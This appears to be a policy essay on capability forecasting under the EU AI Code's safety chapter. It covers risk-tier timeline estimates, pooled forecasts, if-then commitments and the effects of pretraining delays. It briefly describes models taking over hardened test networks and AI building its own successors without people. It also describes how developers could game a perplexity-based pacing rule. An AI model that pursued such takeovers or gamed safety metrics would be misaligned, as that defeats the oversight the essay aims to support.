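Each signatory to the safety chapter must write a framework for managing severe risks. Under Measure 1.1, the framework must describe the company's risk tiers and the safeguards needed at each. For every risk with tiers, the company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys or on forecasts made jointly with other companies. The company must justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties.

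This is an unusually direct legal use of capability forecasts, but the wording leaves several gaps:

- A range such as "2027 to 2029" without a probability can't be scored. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, could ask for the chance within six, 12 and 24 months.
- A company whose model has already reached its top tier has nothing left to forecast unless it defines a higher one.
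- Companies set their own tiers and can change them, as Anthropic did several times between March and July 2026. Measure 1.3 requires a dated changelog with reasons for each change, which would let the AI Office check whether an estimate still refers to the same level.
- Each company forecasts only its own models, while a planner outside the industry needs to know when any company will cross the threshold.

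The median of the companies' estimates can understate the chance that at least one of them crosses a threshold. Suppose five companies each give a 10% chance of crossing it within a year. The median is 10%, but the chance that at least one crosses is 41% if their progress is independent (1 − 0.9⁵) and 10% if they always advance together. The true figure lies between the two, so the AI Office should also ask each company how likely it is that anyone will cross the threshold within the year.

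In March 2026, the signatories' taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, discussed pooling members' forecasts anonymously, perhaps twice a year. Anonymity would let companies contribute without revealing their plans to rivals or investors. But it would prevent anyone from checking which companies forecast well, unless a neutral body kept the names and scored each company privately.

To pool their forecasts, the companies would also have to forecast the same thing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) brought together experts from government, industry, academia and civil society to discuss common risk tiers, and found that developers' varied approaches make it hard to compare them or see the overall risk. Until common tiers exist, a pooled forecast should use a public test, such as taking control of a hardened network, instead of each company's own "high" or "critical" tier.

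Forecasting twice a year is also rather slow. Only one or two rounds would have fallen between AISI's reports on The Last Ones and Zero Energy.

The AI Office's published work since March has focused on matters other than forecasting. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), the July meeting covered copyright, the monitoring of models after release, and "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a company consider advancing its models' capabilities because a competitor has deployed a potentially unsafe system. The summary contains nothing about pooled forecasts. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) lists model safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring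 as the subjects of the safety requests, but not timeline estimates.

Under marginal-risk clauses, a forecast can change what it predicts. If companies learn that their rivals expect to cross a threshold within a year, they have a reason to hurry and may cross it sooner. The AI Office has told companies to use the clauses only in exceptional circumstances. It could further reduce the pressure to hurry by sharing the pooled forecast only with national authorities, but companies and network owners outside the taskforce would then lose the warning.

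A forecast can also lead people to prevent the harm it predicts. If a company protects its network after a warning, the predicted attack may fail and the warning will look mistaken. Forecasters can avoid this problem by predicting the capability separately from the harm and stating whether the harm forecast assumes new safeguards.

### What developers disclose about their own timelines

A company could comply with Measure 1.1 without telling the public anything. Companies have to notify the AI Office of their frameworks, but the measure does not itself require them to publish their estimates, and the Code preserves commercial confidentiality.

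The leading developers' public remarks are much looser than the measure requires, and none of the three examples here is an estimate of when the company will pass its next risk tier. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that AI may be able to build its own successors without human intervention "in the near future", which gives neither a date nor a probability. OpenAI's statement that it could not rule out the "Critical" level for GPT-6 Astra does not indicate how likely it thought that was. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis gave a rough date, but for solving a Millennium Prize Problem.

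Developers know the most about their future models, but predicting an early date can attract investors, and predicting a late one can delay expensive safeguards. Developers also partly control the outcome, since they decide when to train a model and when to stop, so it helps to ask them separately when they plan to finish the next model and what they expect it to be able to do. An outside panel that sees the same confidential evidence can then make its own forecast. A large gap between the two forecasts helps officials see which assumptions to question, though it doesn't show which forecast is right.

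### Rules triggered by tests alone

Some people would rather rely on *if-then commitments* than on forecasts. In such a commitment, a developer promises to take a specified precaution if a test gives a specified result. For example, it might promise not to release any model that can take over a hardened network until safeguards against misuse are in place. People who disagree about when a model will be able to do this can still agree on what to do if one does. The developer has to take the precaution only if the test shows it is needed.

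OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a similar rule for the whole industry, based on perplexity and other measurements. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, and it falls as models improve. Developers would agree not to go below a certain level until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think the rule would help, but less than other ways of slowing development. They object that developers could game it, for example by building a highly capable model that never uses the letter Z and therefore predicts ordinary text badly. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture progress made after the first stage of training.

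The usual reply to if-then commitments is that they leave no time to build the precaution. The events of 2026 allow a comparison, using a safeguard that takes nine months:

| What starts the work | Start | Ready |
|---|---|---|
| A model takes over Zero Energy | December 2026 | September 2027 |
| A model completes The Last Ones, the small test network | April 2026 | January 2027 |
| A forecast gives more than 5% to a takeover of a hardened network within nine months (supposing this happened in February) | February 2026 | November 2026 |

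Waiting for the dangerous result before starting a nine-month project would leave a gap of nine months. Using the easier test, The Last Ones, as the trigger would reduce that gap to about a month. But choosing this trigger relies on a forecast, which nobody has written down, that the harder network will remain unsolved for at least nine more months. The actual interval was about eight months, which was nearly long enough, partly by luck.

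The third row relies on a guess that a forecaster would have said 5% in February, which would have been reasonable because AISI's estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks had just fallen sharply. But the developer would have had to start spending based on a trend, before any model had taken over even the small network, and many managers would have refused.

As defenders of if-then commitments point out, a developer can hold back its own model, so a commitment it keeps protects users without any forecast. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026) reports that Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June 2026 and, by Amodei's account, probably gave up much of a several-month lead. A forecast can still save money. If holding a model for nine months costs ten times as much as building the safeguard early, the developer should build early whenever the chance of needing the safeguard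 exceeds 10%.

The answer is weaker for people the developer's commitment doesn't protect. Anthropic can't stop another company from releasing a similar model, and open-weight models trail the leading ones by only months. A company that needs a year to secure its network has to begin before the leading developers' tests come back positive. Developers also have to start strengthening their own security before then, because thieves can copy a model before its release.

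The two approaches work better together, with developers using forecasts to decide when to start preparing and tests to decide whether to release. The EU Code already requires signatories to describe the safeguards for each tier and to estimate when they will pass the next one, but it doesn't link the two requirements. A developer could link them by promising to start building the next tier's safeguards once an independent panel puts the chance of reaching that tier within the lead time above a stated figure. This would be an if-then commitment with a forecast as its condition, and it would give the panel's forecast a consequence, which most published forecasts lack.

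### Forecasting the effect of a delay

In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. On 30 November, he announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. He said the purpose was to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, and he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

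The next day the AI Futures Project published a forecast of the effect. The project can run its model of AI progress with and without a policy to estimate what the policy causes, which an ordinary conditional forecast can't do. Lifland gives the median results for the delay and for another policy, under which a company waits before using each new frontier model to research better models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days.

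| Measure | Milestone | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

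The six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only about a twentieth of its length, because Anthropic's other research continues. The figures for the waits assume that companies apply the waits throughout the period when AI is automating AI research and, for the longer wait, to every small improvement from January 2027. Lifland calls that assumption generous, and also thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the six-week delay.

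Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran similar policies on the AI Futures Project's model. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. They explain that research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Their results help check the calculations but are not independent evidence, because any mistake in the model would affect both sets of figures.

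The model's record is also a reason for caution, because in August it gave the speed-up at Anthropic a very low probability. Errors in the predicted date may partly cancel when two runs of the same model are compared, but an error about what drives progress will not. If new pretraining matters more than it does in the model, the effect of the delay could be weeks. An official should ask for results under several assumptions about pretraining and not rely on the 2–3 day estimate alone.

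Even if the figure is right, the delay may still have been useful. It gave defenders who worry about AI capabilities in general two or three more days, and gave Anthropic's own security team about six more weeks before the new model exists and thieves can try to steal it. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, adds that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety work, which could slow progress further.

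The forecast also doesn't determine what to do next. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, and believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland would pause research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown, because he thinks making the risk very small would probably take many years. Both could accept the same estimate of two or three days and still disagree about whether a longer delay is worthwhile.

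Outsiders can't easily check the delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. The company did disclose a delay of more than a month in its October filing to investors, which is some evidence that it happened, because a false statement there carries legal risk. But to measure the effect of such delays, a regulator needs to know the planned date beforehand. Developers could give their training schedules to an outside evaluator, who would report any change without publishing the schedule.

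### What an official should ask

An official who receives a capability forecast can learn most of what matters from a few questions:

- What would we do differently if the probability were twice as high, or half? If the answer is nothing, the forecast isn't worth paying for.
- How likely is the capability to arrive before our protection is ready?
- Does the forecast concern one company's models or anyone's, and does it include models that a company uses only internally?
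- Who made it, and what would they gain from an earlier or later date?
- How did the same people do on similar questions against a simple trend, and have they already corrected for their past errors?
- What does it assume about new safeguards, laws and pauses?
- If it estimates the effect of a policy, which assumption changes the answer most?

The official should also ask what happens to the plan if the forecast is wrong in either direction. thezvi argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than a fast 2027 would allow, or if it has no fallback should the crucial events come later. For example, an emergency rule that expires at the end of 2027 would lack a fallback unless lawmakers could renew it quickly.

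Governments need staff with time to ask these questions. The people who drafted the EU's safety chapter found that the AI Office's staff were exceptional but few, and so busy with urgent deadlines that no one had the job of tracking the frontier of AI development. They urged the European Commission to set up a foresight unit staffed by people with a strong record of technical work on the most advanced models.
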